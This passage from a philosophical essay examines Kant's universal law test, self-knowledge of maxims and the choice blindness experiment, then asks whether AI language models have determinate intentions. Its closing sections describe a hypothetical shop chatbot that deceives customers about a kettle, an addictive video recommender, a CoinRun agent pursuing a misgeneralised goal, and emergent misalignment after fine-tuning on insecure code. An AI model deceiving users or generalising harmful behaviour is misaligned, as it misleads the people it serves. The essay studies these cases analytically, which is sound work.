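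Nyholm answers that maxims are by definition very general, so the strawberry principle is not a maxim. Hoesch and Sticker, who trace this answer to *Do We Always Act on Maxims?* (2017), reply that very general maxims have the opposite defect. Suppose a man has promised to lend a friend money for luxuries, but needs the same money to repay a poor creditor. If his maxim is to keep promises to friends no matter what, he cannot will it as a universal law, because he might one day be the creditor. If it contains an unstated exception for cases where something else is at stake, it does not apply to this case. If all maxims were this general, few acts would have a permissible maxim to support them.

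Hoesch and Sticker therefore require that a permissible maxim mention *only* morally relevant features, though it need not mention all of them. This rules out the white dress and the strawberries. It allows policies such as keeping promises even at a small cost to a third person, as long as nothing else is at stake. The egoist could have paid his debt on such a policy, but no permissible maxim would allow anyone to steal the wallet.

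Leaving a relevant feature of the act out of the maxim does not help a wrongdoer much. A man pointing a loaded gun at someone might say his maxim is to move his finger when he feels like it. But that maxim is too general to pass the test. If everyone acted on it, everyone would be in constant danger of getting shot, so nobody could rationally will it.

The requirement depends on an account of moral relevance. Hoesch and Sticker count a feature as relevant if it affects our reasons for wanting some state of affairs to come about. When someone stands to gain a benefit, it matters how badly off she is and whether others need it more, but not what sex or colour she is. These reasons are not yet duties, so the account is not strictly circular, but it brings in a substantive view about what is worth wanting, which is the second horn of Freyenhagen's dilemma.

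In return, it handles a case that the variation test could not, that of a man who helps all his neighbours except members of one immigrant group. Hoesch and Sticker can reject his maxim immediately because a person's origin is morally irrelevant, but they do so before universalising it. If the man insists that origin does give him a reason, they have to argue with him about that, and the universal law test will not settle the argument.

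Lying is a harder case for them. They consider the maxim of making one's friends happy as long as one violates nobody's right to physical integrity, which seems to permit flattering lies. They suspect that nobody could rationally will a world full of such lies, because it would lack the trust that makes friendship valuable, but they leave the question open. They follow Parfit in asking only what people could will, and so leave out the contradiction in conception, which would make the question easier to answer. If everyone told flattering lies to friends, nobody would believe a compliment, and the lies would please nobody. A person willing to use every means short of violence is therefore committed to a rule that would stop working if everyone followed it.

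### Rosa Parks and the rules of moral salience

Even a permissible maxim may not determine what a person should do. Freyenhagen gives the example of Rosa Parks, who could not work out where to sit from the maxim of acting against unjust practices by permissible means.

Hoesch and Sticker's proposal removes only the other difficulty in her case, that the maxim of always sitting at the front fails the test. That failure no longer matters, because a passenger could also sit there on the maxim of taking any free seat as long as nothing further is at stake. But a law forbids her to sit there. If she has any reason to obey a segregation law, something further is at stake and the maxim doesn't apply to her case. If she has none, she may sit down. So she has to judge the law first, as she did with the more abstract maxim.

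The principle from the variation test, refusing to let the bus company seat her by race, guides her better because with it she knows what to do when the driver tells her to move. The universal law test can also help assess this principle. A man might refuse to let a railway seat him by the price of his ticket, and sit in first class on a cheap one. If everyone did this, the railway would have no reason to maintain a first class, and he could not get what he wants. Her refusal does not depend on racial seating in this way, so the test distinguishes the two cases, though it does not determine how much weight the law should have.

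Hegelians raise the same complaint about duties in general. Freyenhagen points out on their behalf that respecting another person required different things in twelfth-century Japan than it does in Sweden today. What people owe the needy may depend on whether the state already taxes them to provide for the poor. Kantians usually answer that the duty stays the same and only its application changes. Herman calls the knowledge that connects a duty to its application "middle theory". O'Neill's host needs some of it too, since she cannot make a visitor welcome without knowing what counts as a welcome where she lives.

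Herman's rules of moral salience, which people learn as they grow up, serve a related purpose. She observes that the agents in Kant's examples are suspicious of their plans before they test them. The man who wants to borrow on a false promise tests his plan because he knows that deceiving people is questionable. She doubts that any method of assessing maxims could work for someone with no moral knowledge. That seems right, and this limitation is not specific to Kant's method.

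Freyenhagen uses two historical cases to support his doubt that people with this knowledge still need the test. Many of those who hid Jews from the Nazis saw people in danger and helped them without consulting a principle. Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps, claimed at his trial that he had always tried to live by Kant's principle. Neither case is decisive, because good people may act correctly without being able to explain why, and Freyenhagen accepts that Eichmann's misuse of the principle does not show that it is always useless.

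His objection about upbringing is more serious. A society that segregates its buses will probably also teach its children that segregation is normal. A driver who grew up there may send black passengers to the back without noticing anything to test. Whether he can use Kant's principle properly then depends partly on luck, which makes it harder to blame him. The objection also threatens the claim that the principle gives people a standard for judging their own society. Herman answers that people can criticise their rules of salience by appealing to the value of humanity as an end in itself. Freyenhagen replies that if they need those rules to apply the value, the value cannot be an independent check on the rules.

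This reply goes too far. A bookkeeper's arithmetic depends on the figures in the ledger, but it can still show that they do not add up. Similarly, a driver who would never accept being sent to the back because of his own colour can find that he cannot will his rule for everyone, even though he learned it as a child. But Freyenhagen is right about the driver to whom the question never occurs. The test cannot help him, just as arithmetic cannot detect a payment that nobody entered. Someone else has to raise the question, as a passenger does when she refuses to move.

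### Nyholm's defence and Sticker's answer

Many Kantians have responded to counterexamples like these by abandoning the universal law test in favour of Kant's formula of humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means. In *Kant's universal law formula revisited*, Nyholm defends the test. He argues that the usual objections rest on misleading translations of Kant's key terms and on selective attention to his examples. Like defenders of the life-rule reading, he also argues that the principles in the counterexamples are not maxims in Kant's sense. On this view, a resolution always to sit at the front of the bus is too narrow to test, so its failure would not count against Kant.

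Sticker answers in *Maxims and the Role of Moral Principles* (2021) that this leaves very little use for the test. Some of the remaining principles are clearly permissible, so nobody needs to universalise them. Others are vague, and the way to evaluate them is to clarify their central terms. He adds that the problem persists even if Kant's formulas are not meant for determining which acts are right and wrong.

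The maxim of opposing unjust practices by permissible means fits Sticker's description well. It is obviously acceptable, and a passenger who wonders how to apply it needs to think about injustice. Imagining that everyone shares her maxim won't help her do that. But another general maxim, to let no insult go unavenged, is neither vague nor clearly permissible, and whole societies have admired it. We find the conflict in it only by imagining that everyone acts on it.

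With other general maxims, we learn something from the test only after making them more specific, as Kant did when he applied his maxim about growing rich to the unrecorded deposit. If the rule about such deposits is too narrow to test, he cannot make his argument against the maxim. Nyholm's defence therefore needs a way to exclude the resolution about bus seats without excluding the rule about deposits. Generality alone does not provide one, because people have occasion to choose a bus seat far more often than to deny an unrecorded deposit.

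## How people know their own maxims

To test a maxim, a person has to know what it is, and Kant doubted that people can be certain of their own maxims. This doubt threatens O'Neill's answer to Anscombe, which was that what actually guides an agent settles how to describe the act. If nobody can find out what guides an agent, that answer helps little more than having no rule about descriptions. How serious the threat is depends on what Kant thought was hidden.

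### What Kant says is hidden

In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that experience cannot establish with complete certainty even one case in which the maxim of a dutiful act rested on moral grounds alone. Even when a person examines himself as severely as he can and finds nothing except duty that could have moved him to a great sacrifice, a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause, because "we can never fully get behind the covert incentives". This uncertainty concerns the purity of a motive. A merchant who charges a child the fair price knows that he does so but cannot be sure that he does it only because it is honest.

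In the *Religion*, Kant extends the doubt to maxims themselves. He says that people can observe unlawful acts and, at least in themselves, that they knew the acts were unlawful, but that they cannot observe maxims in this way, sometimes not even their own. The word "sometimes" makes this claim weaker than Mandle's version, on which people never directly observe their maxims. In a passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* quoted in Messina's *Kant and the Priority of Self-Knowledge* (2013), Kant says that nobody can see far enough into his own heart to be quite certain, even in a single action, that his intention was pure and his disposition sincere. Later in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he calls the depths of the heart unfathomable.

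These passages rule out certainty but not well-founded opinion, and they apply more to some kinds of self-knowledge than to others. Karl Weber's specific intention is to get forty thalers from Hartung this morning, and the passages give him no reason to doubt that he intends this. His underlying intention is to get money by a promise he will not keep. He might hide this from himself by imagining that he will somehow repay Hartung after all. He can never observe his fundamental disposition, the ranking of duty and self-love behind all his maxims, and has to infer it.

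Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, finds in Kant two obstacles to knowing one's own maxims. Introspection cannot reach the ground of a person's maxims, because it reveals only how the self appears to itself, much as the senses reveal how things appear. The purity of a maxim is hidden because people like to think well of themselves. Ware considers self-deception the greater threat, and it is also the main threat to knowledge of an underlying intention. Weber, for example, could recognize that he means to deceive Hartung, but he prefers not to.

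Ware notes that, on Kant's view, people who deceive themselves in this way credit themselves with nobler motives than they have, and never mistake a virtuous motive for a selfish one. That is probably too simple, since a man who prides himself on being hard-headed may insist that he mended his neighbour's fence only to keep the sheep out. Still, someone who concludes that his maxim is shabby usually has no motive for getting it wrong, so a flattering conclusion needs more scrutiny than an unflattering one.

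### A duty to know one's own heart

Kant nevertheless says that the first command of all duties to oneself is to know one's heart, "whether it is good or evil", and whether the source of one's actions is pure. He also holds that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ware tries to reconcile these claims by working out what the duty requires.

The duty to know oneself includes knowing one's own habits, excuses and failings, because people judge themselves more leniently than they judge the species. It does not require people to know their talents, since a steady hand is as useful to a murderer as to a surgeon. It also does not require them to know that human beings in general are inclined to evil, because experience teaches everyone that, and a duty to know what one cannot help knowing would be empty. Knowing that human beings also have a predisposition to good is more useful, because it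 keeps people from despising mankind, themselves included.

Since introspection is unreliable, a person has to learn about his disposition from his conduct. In the *Religion*, Kant says that someone who resolved to reform and has since behaved steadily better for a sufficiently long time may infer that his disposition has improved, though only as a conjecture. Ware points out that a record of good deeds does not show how someone would respond to a harder temptation, that Kant never says how long is sufficient, and that someone who reforms a week before his death has no time to build up a record.

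Later in the *Religion*, Kant suggests that the person imagine a judge examining his whole life, including the years before he reformed. The contrast between his old and new conduct can then count as evidence even if the new period is short. Ware thinks the contrast also indicates that the change is stable. That seems optimistic, because people who change dramatically also relapse.

Kant has people judge themselves. He thinks they would try to sway an outside judge with excuses and displays of remorse, but would be sterner with themselves. Ware points out that this is an odd view, given how prone people are to self-deception, and uses Kant's theory of conscience to explain it. A person uses his understanding to work out his duty, and he can get this wrong. Conscience judges whether he acted on what he took to be his duty, and whether he examined the question carefully. Kant claims that nobody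 can be mistaken about whether he has put the question to his own reason at all. On Ware's account, people can therefore fulfil the duty of self-knowledge by examining themselves with due care, and can know they have done so even though the result stays uncertain.

This makes the duty coherent, because it no longer commands certainty, but the duty then protects people less well from deceiving themselves. Hegel's man with the deposit may have spent several evenings thinking about who owned the money before deciding it was his. He knows that he examined the question, but he is likely to deceive himself about whether he examined it carefully or only looked for an answer he would like. Ware treats the care of the examination as secondary to the awareness of having made one, yet someone who examines a question dishonestly is also aware of having examined it.

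This duty also doesn't match what the universal law test needs. Ware argues that O'Neill misunderstands the duty when she treats self-knowledge as guidance for action. In his view, the duty concerns the ground of a person's maxims and does not require anyone to find out whether his acts match the principles he thinks he acts on. But a person needs to find this out to test the maxim of an act he has already done.

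Messina attributes a more useful procedure for this purpose to O'Neill, although he reports that she eventually rejected it. The person goes back and forth between the maxims he consciously formulates and his behaviour over time. He needs both, because his formulations may be self-serving and his behaviour fits too many maxims. Messina illustrates the second problem with Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who gives his last twenty roubles to a dead drunkard's family. An onlooker supposes Raskolnikov wants to hire a prostitute. Raskolnikov knows this is false, so his own view of the act rules out one explanation. But he is not sure whether he acted from guilt about the murder or sympathy for the family.

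### Discovering a maxim and choosing one

If even Raskolnikov cannot say what his maxim was, a critic may conclude that the universal law test is useless. A person could apply the test to any maxim, but he would never know whether that maxim was his own.

Part of the answer is that much of what Kant says is hidden does not affect the verdict. Suppose the merchant cannot tell whether he charges fair prices for the sake of honesty or his reputation. The maxim about reputation passes, as Baron pointed out, and so does the maxim of honesty. He can therefore learn that he may go on charging fair prices, even if he never learns whether doing so has moral worth. Uncertainty about a maxim matters to the test only when the maxims a person might be acting on would get different verdicts.

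The two maxims get different verdicts in the case of Hegel's man, where "keep what is mine" passes and "keep whatever others have left with me" fails. If he asks in old age which of these he acted on, he has to discover a fact about his past, and he may fail. But suppose he still has the money in his desk and is deciding what to do with it. He has not yet acted, so there is no maxim of the act for him to discover. He has to choose one, and he can test it first. Kant's principle is a command to act only on certain maxims, so it is addressed to people who are still deciding, like the borrower in his best-known example, who has not yet asked anybody for money.

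The American philosopher Richard Moran gives a general account of this kind of self-knowledge in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks a woman whether she intends to go to a party, she normally thinks about the party rather than looking for evidence about herself, as her biographer would. If she decides to go, she thereby knows that she intends to. In the same way, Weber can stop outside Hartung's door and decide to borrow only what he can repay. He thereby knows that this is now his maxim, without having to look for evidence about himself.

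Moran's account fits Kant's view that people freely adopt their maxims, since it would be strange if they had to work out afterwards from clues what they had adopted. But the account covers only what a person can settle by deliberating. It doesn't help a judge who has to decide what Weber intended last May, or Weber himself if he wonders about it in prison. It also doesn't cover a person's fundamental disposition, which even a sincere vow to put duty first does not settle.

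### Choosing one maxim and acting on another

A reply can draw on the *Groundwork* itself. Just before he takes up hidden motives, Kant describes a propensity "to ratiocinate against those strict laws of duty". People feel their needs and wishes as a powerful counterweight to duty, so they begin to argue that the law does not hold or is not so strict, and they adapt it to what they want where they can. Kant uses this to explain why ordinary people, whose moral judgment he otherwise trusts, need philosophy. He says that innocence is splendid but easily seduced, and a clear statement of the moral principle is meant to protect it.

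In that passage people tamper with the law, but a person can also leave the law unchanged and distort his account of himself. Suppose the man with the deposit decides to keep the money safe until the heirs come forward. That maxim passes the test, and he adopts it sincerely. Over the winter he borrows a little of the money, then more. He never writes to the heirs, and when a stranger asks about the estate, he says he knows nothing about it. He had made a decision and knew what it was, but it didn't guide anything he did afterwards.

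Moran discusses a related case from Sartre, a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop and now stands in front of the gaming table. His record gives him good reason to expect he will play. Yet he cannot settle the question by consulting his record, because whether he plays is still for him to decide. He would be wrong to treat his resolution as a guarantee or his past as an excuse.

A deliberating person chooses a maxim that he proposes to act on, and it becomes the underlying intention of his act only if it then controls what he does. This limits the reply to the critic, because a person can use the test to learn whether his proposed maxim is permissible, but that permission covers him only while he acts on the maxim. The man with the deposit correctly judged that he could keep the money safe, but he then spent it, which that judgment did not cover.

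He could have partly protected himself by asking, before he relied on the maxim, what else it required of him, and then doing some of it immediately, such as writing to the heirs or lodging a statement with a notary. If he had found himself putting off the letter, he would have learned something about his real maxim while he still had time to change it. This is the variation test applied to future conduct, except that he would not have had to trust his own answer to a hypothetical question. He might have been wrong to believe that he would pay heirs who had no proof of the deposit, but once he had sent them proof, that question would no longer have arisen.

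### The choice blindness experiment

Kant blames vanity for most of people's errors about themselves. An experiment at Lund University in Sweden suggests that people can also be badly wrong about a choice when they have no motive to be. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter gave the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

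After the researchers excluded two participants who had seen through the trick, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed only 46 of these (13 per cent) at the time. They had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose. Even with unlimited time and a set of less similar faces, they noticed no more than 27 per cent of the swaps at the time. The researchers interviewed everyone afterwards, explained the trick, and let those who then said they had noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Counting every kind of detection, participants caught at most 26 per cent of all the swaps. Among those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have noticed such a swap.

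The participants' explanations matter more for maxims. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped judged how emotional, detailed and confident each explanation was. Johansson and colleagues found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the participant had never made, so nobody could have told a true explanation from an invented one by how sure the speaker sounded. Some participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say she chose her for her dark hair. Others described the face they had really chosen, even though the picture in their hand did not fit the description, which shows that participants had not always lost track of their original reasons.

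Later studies found the same effect in other kinds of choices. Hall (2010) had people choose between tastes or smells and then secretly switched the containers. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches, and they missed at least half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applied the method to investments and pensions, says a principal finding of such studies is that many people miss the manipulation even when researchers allow for attention, engagement and social pressure. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but were afraid to say so.

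The experiment has also had critics, including Moore and Haggard. Hall, Johansson and colleagues replied to them in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), presenting the method as a way to continue the work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose 1977 paper questioned what people can report about their own mental processes. Johansson and colleagues argue that earlier studies in that tradition could expose false explanations only by comparing groups, while the card trick can expose one in a single person. They draw no conclusion about what causes the effect, and they have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them.

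The participants knew their underlying intention, which was to pick the face they liked better, as the experimenter had asked. They were wrong about which face they had picked and why, which are matters of specific intention. The result therefore doesn't show that people do not know their own principles. Specific intentions had seemed the easiest things to know, and they may well be while a person is choosing, but a few seconds later, given misleading evidence, he may no longer know them.

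Choosing a face also leaves little evidence that could correct a mistake. A man who avenges insults, by contrast, has done so many times, in front of people who remember, and he will soon have another opportunity. If he claims to be forgiving, his brother can remind him of the time he sued someone over an insult. In this respect, an enduring principle is easier to check than a passing preference. But people also have stronger motives to misdescribe their principles, and the experiment doesn't measure how often they do.

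The experiment does weaken the proposal, common among Kantians, that the maxim to test is the one the agent sincerely believes he acted on. The participants were sincere, and their confidence was no evidence that they were right. Conscience as Ware describes it would not have warned them either, since they had looked at the faces and thought about the question. This is a problem for judging past acts. It is less of a problem for the account of deliberation, because a person who is still deciding does not have to remember why he decided.

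The two may be connected, however. Johansson and colleagues mention a further study, unpublished at the time, in which handing people the wrong picture changed their later preferences. If principles behave in the same way, a person's false account of why they acted can become a true account of why they act later. A man who once returned a deposit out of fear, but has since told everybody he did it out of honesty, may return the next one out of honesty.

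## Whether an AI system has a determinate underlying intention

Raskolnikov could not tell whether guilt or sympathy had made him give away his last twenty roubles. O'Neill's answer to Anscombe assumes that there is still a fact about what made him do it, whether or not anybody discovers it. An intention is determinate if there is such a fact, and indeterminate if several descriptions of it are equally good. It is much less obvious that any such fact exists for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

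A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. To produce a reply, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Companies first train the network to predict words in an enormous body of human writing, and then usually train it further on ratings of its replies.

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot built on such a model. In instructions that customers do not see, the shop tells it to recommend the shop's own kettle. A customer asks for the quietest kettle, and the chatbot names the shop's own, although its instructions list that kettle as the loudest. If its principle is to misdescribe kettles in order to sell them, the principle fails the universal law test, because customers who knew that every chatbot did this would ignore the recommendations. If its principle is to recommend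 what the shop stocks, it passes. The result depends on which principle is tested, which is Anscombe's problem, and O'Neill's solution works only if one of these principles actually guides the chatbot.

### What the test needs

The principle has to control the chatbot's more specific choices, such as which kettle to name and how to praise it. It also has to pass the variation test by staying the same when incidental details change. If a stray comma were enough to change whether the chatbot deceived a customer or was honest, no principle about honesty would be guiding it.

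The principle must also be the chatbot's own. Suppose Weber dictates his false promise to a clerk who suspects nothing. The clerk writes down every word, but the maxim of deceiving Hartung is Weber's. The clerk's maxim is to take dictation accurately, and the pen has no maxim. The chatbot might be in the position of Weber, the clerk or the pen.

### A formal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that applies to machines. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not light the fire if he could get the money without it, so he intends to get the money. He would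 still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

The formal version compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative policy π′. A policy assigns an action to each situation, and the utility U measures how good the result is for the agent. The agent intends the outcomes Y in the situations W if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in W as π would have made it],

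where E is the expected value, and if no smaller set of outcomes or situations would satisfy the inequality.

Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that recommends videos. The user is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and the algorithm can detect which. It can show comedy, drama or an addictive video that the user will watch regardless of this preference. It gets one point if the user watches and none otherwise. Suppose it always shows the addictive video, and the alternative is always showing comedy.

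| Policy | Points if the user wants comedy | Points if the user wants drama | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy, but a user who wants drama is certain to watch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the algorithm always showed comedy, it would lose half a point. A guarantee that a user who wants drama will watch anyway makes up the loss, and no smaller guarantee does. So by the definition, the algorithm intends a user who wants drama to watch. By the same reasoning, with always showing drama as the alternative, it intends a user who wants comedy to watch. If the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, the algorithm still gets its point, but it does not intend this, because it would have got the point whatever it showed.

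This calculation identifies the end but not the whole maxim. An algorithm that always shows users what they want also earns one point, so by the same reasoning it also intends them to watch. The two algorithms share an end, as Weber and an honest borrower do, although one of them works by addiction. We can distinguish them by adding a variable for craving, which the addictive videos cause and which makes people watch. Only the addictive algorithm then intends the craving. But somebody has to think of adding that variable, so we still face the problem of relevant descriptions, now as a question about which variables to include.

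Since nobody can look up a chatbot's utilities, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition, in which an observer fixes an outcome in advance and sees whether the system changes its policy. They prove that this agrees with the first definition for a system that does what is best for it under every intervention and changes its policy only for a definite gain. They argue that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 comes close enough to this for the method to be useful, though they admit it is unclear how well language models fit the assumption. In the shop, we could apply the method by telling the chatbot that the customer has already bought the shop's kettle and is just curious. If it now names the quietest kettle correctly, that is evidence that its earlier answer was a means to a sale.

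### The instruction

The shop's instruction is the most obvious candidate for the chatbot's underlying intention. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay first posted on the forum LessWrong, similarly holds that a language model's "goal" depends on the task somebody assigns it.

Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana unprompted, it agreed. When the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting, this time at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. When the instruction added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 hinted first at monkeys and then at bananas.

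In these conversations the instruction controls GPT-4's specific choices, much as the host's wish to make her visitor welcome controls her choice of coffee and mug. The goal can still be an underlying intention even though it disappears when the conversation ends, since the host's intention also lasted only one afternoon. The difficulty is that if the researchers had written "cherry", GPT-4 would presumably have hinted at cherries. The banana is then a replaceable detail, and the principle that controls it is to do what the instructions say.

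Even that is too simple, because GPT-4 refuses some requests. Its principle might be to follow instructions unless doing so is harmful, which is roughly what OpenAI trained it to do. Two human shop assistants might both obey a manager who tells them to push the shop's own kettle, but one of them would stop as soon as a customer said she needed a quiet kettle because of a sleeping baby. Their instructions are the same, but their maxims differ in how far each will go because a manager said so. The same question arises about how far the chatbot will go in following instructions.

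### The objective used in training

If the chatbot's general principle comes from its training, that principle might be the objective the engineers used. Its underlying intention would then be to predict the next word or to get high ratings.

Predicting the next word is a poor candidate for the chatbot's underlying intention. It describes honest and dishonest replies equally well, so it does not explain why the chatbot named the loud kettle. Getting high ratings is more plausible, because it might explain flattery or overconfidence. But a system does not always learn to pursue what its training rewarded.

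Ward and colleagues discuss a clear case of this from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. In experiments by di Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on such levels ignored the coin when it was somewhere else and ran to the end. The agent kept running to the right even when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Since guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's policy, the coin alone was not its reason for running. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it.

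Parents who praise a boy for a tidy room may likewise teach him either to tidy it or to push everything under the bed. The training objective helps explain how a system got its principle, but we cannot identify the principle from the objective alone. The second CoinRun agent's principle did match its objective, but the researchers had to move the coins to find that out.

### The persona and the role-play view

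Training and instructions together produce a persona, the character a model maintains in conversation. Daily Nous (2025) quotes an interview with Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic. She says the company saw this work from the outset as a way to make the model behave well, not as a product consideration, and that she tries to get Claude to behave as anyone ideally should in its position. If the training succeeded, the persona would have a principle general enough to guide its answers on subjects as different as kettles, tax returns and grief.

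On one influential view, such a principle could not literally be the model's intention. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot plays a part described by its instructions and the conversation so far. The novels, interviews and film scripts in its training data supply a vast range of characters, including helpful assistants and rejected lovers. This is how Microsoft's Bing chatbot could declare its love for a user in 2023.

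Shanahan and colleagues add that the model does not even settle on one character. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a user tells a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. It had therefore never chosen one, and at each point there was only a range of objects consistent with its answers so far. Shanahan and colleagues think the character is likewise a range of possibilities that narrows as the conversation goes on.

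In the kettle example, this means that the chatbot's answer may be consistent with a dishonest salesman, an obedient employee and a well-meaning muddler, and that there is not yet a fact about which of these the chatbot is. A human assistant might seem just as ambiguous to the customer, but on O'Neill's account there would be a fact about which she was.

However, the game does not prove that the chatbot lacks a determinate underlying intention. An underlying intention can be determinate while the specific intentions are not, as when a host has decided to offer a drink but not which one. The chatbot names different objects when the user regenerates the last reply, but they all fit its earlier answers. The principle of answering consistently stays constant, and O'Neill is interested in intentions at that level. The game is also a special case because nothing in the instructions favours a teapot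 over a bicycle. If the user asks for the capital of France instead, the chatbot will give the same answer nearly every time.

Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a chatbot could easily fix its object by recording it in a monologue hidden from the user. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply. Shanahan and colleagues also concentrate on base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further on ratings. Training on ratings favours some characters over others, so it should reduce the number of characters the model might be playing, though not necessarily to one.

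Their deeper claim is that there is no agent behind the characters. They describe the model as a simulator with no beliefs or goals of its own, and say that a chatbot acts but "doesn't act *for itself*", unlike a human actor, who plays a villain to earn a living. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) similarly denies that a language model is an individual who decides to pretend. But if nothing underneath is pretending, then there is no second intention behind the persona's. There cannot be an honest model behind a persona that deceives customers, and the persona remains the best candidate for whatever guides the replies. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between role-playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once the chatbot can send emails.

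Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. On their view, the chatbot did not lie about the kettle, because it did not say anything. At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. The universal law test requires neither meaningful speech nor complete cognitive agency. A system could lack the intentions that give words their meaning and still have a stable principle that determines which kettle it names. If it lacks such a principle too, we can still test the maxim of the shop, which wrote the instruction and put the chatbot in front of customers.

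### Interpretationism

Some philosophers, including Harvey Lederman and Simon Goldstein, approach these questions through interpretationism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) presents this as the theory that beliefs, desires and intentions are patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole. On this theory, a system has them if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. It then hardly matters that a chatbot is playing a part, if it plays the part consistently enough.

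*AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that interpretationists such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett also require talk of beliefs and desires to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Without this condition, intentions would be too easy to attribute, since we can describe even a thermometer as believing that the room is cold. If a primitive chatbot prints "Try our own kettle!" whatever the customer types, we explain it best by citing its one line of code. A chatbot that adapts its pitch to the customer's budget and kitchen, and drops the pitch once the customer has paid, is much easier to predict if we suppose that it aims at a sale.

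Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, apply this condition to personas, which they call characters. They compare a conversation with a chatbot to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Attributing desires to the Queen helps us predict the game, but attributing them to Roberta works better, because she decides what the Queen will do. The two players' minds are enough to explain the game, so we don't need to attribute minds to their characters as well. Keeling and Street argue that in a conversation with a language model, no one else decides what the character will do, so the most efficient way to predict the conversation is to attribute beliefs and intentions to the character itself. On Dennett's theory, that is enough for the character to have them. Keeling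 and Street do not claim to have shown that the theory is true.

Keeling and Street are answering Jonathan Birch, who thinks the lasting character is an illusion. Birch points out that one reply in a conversation may be processed in a data centre in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, with only the text of the conversation connecting them. Keeling and Street reply that Birch looks for the character inside the model, whereas it exists in the exchange between user and model, and the text preserves it. Two identical copies of a model that read the same text will also continue it with the same dispositions. This seems right as far as control is concerned. If the chatbot's replies follow the same principle whichever computer produces them, the principle survives a change of computer, just as the host's principle survives a change of mug. The case is less clear when a company passes some questions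 to a smaller and cheaper model, which may not have the same dispositions.

According to interpretationism, if two principles both predicted everything the chatbot would do in any circumstances, its intention would be indeterminate, because no further fact would decide between them. This would matter little, since both principles would pass the test for contradiction in conception or both would fail it. It would be a more serious problem if no principle predicted the chatbot's behaviour well. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard this as the crucial issue. They argue that language models probably represent the world, but that beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

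It is also unclear whether the intention would belong to the individual conversation or to the model, two candidates that *The Pando Problem* contrasts. Chalmers prefers the conversation in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says users talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to a particular thread of conversation, where "quasi" leaves open whether it has a real mind. If he is right, the shop's chatbot may have different maxims with different customers. To attribute a principle to the model, we would need a pattern across many conversations with different people and instructions.

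### Emergent misalignment

An experiment by Betley and colleagues, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), gives some evidence of such a pattern. The researchers further trained language models that had already learned to behave well, using examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model for writing code.

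Models trained further on secure code did not show the change, so further training alone did not cause it. In another control, models trained on insecure code presented as educational did not give harmful answers to general questions, so the insecure code alone was not the cause either.

This comparison works much like a variation test on the training, because the act of writing insecure code stays the same while the apparent reason for it changes. A teacher who writes a flawed program for students to take apart has a different maxim from a contractor who slips the same program to a client, and we would expect only the contractor to cheat people in other ways. The models generalised in the same way. Training on the acts therefore seems to have changed something more general than the acts themselves, and this affected how the models answered unrelated questions. Kant reasoned similarly when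 he inferred a common ground from a person's various evil maxims.

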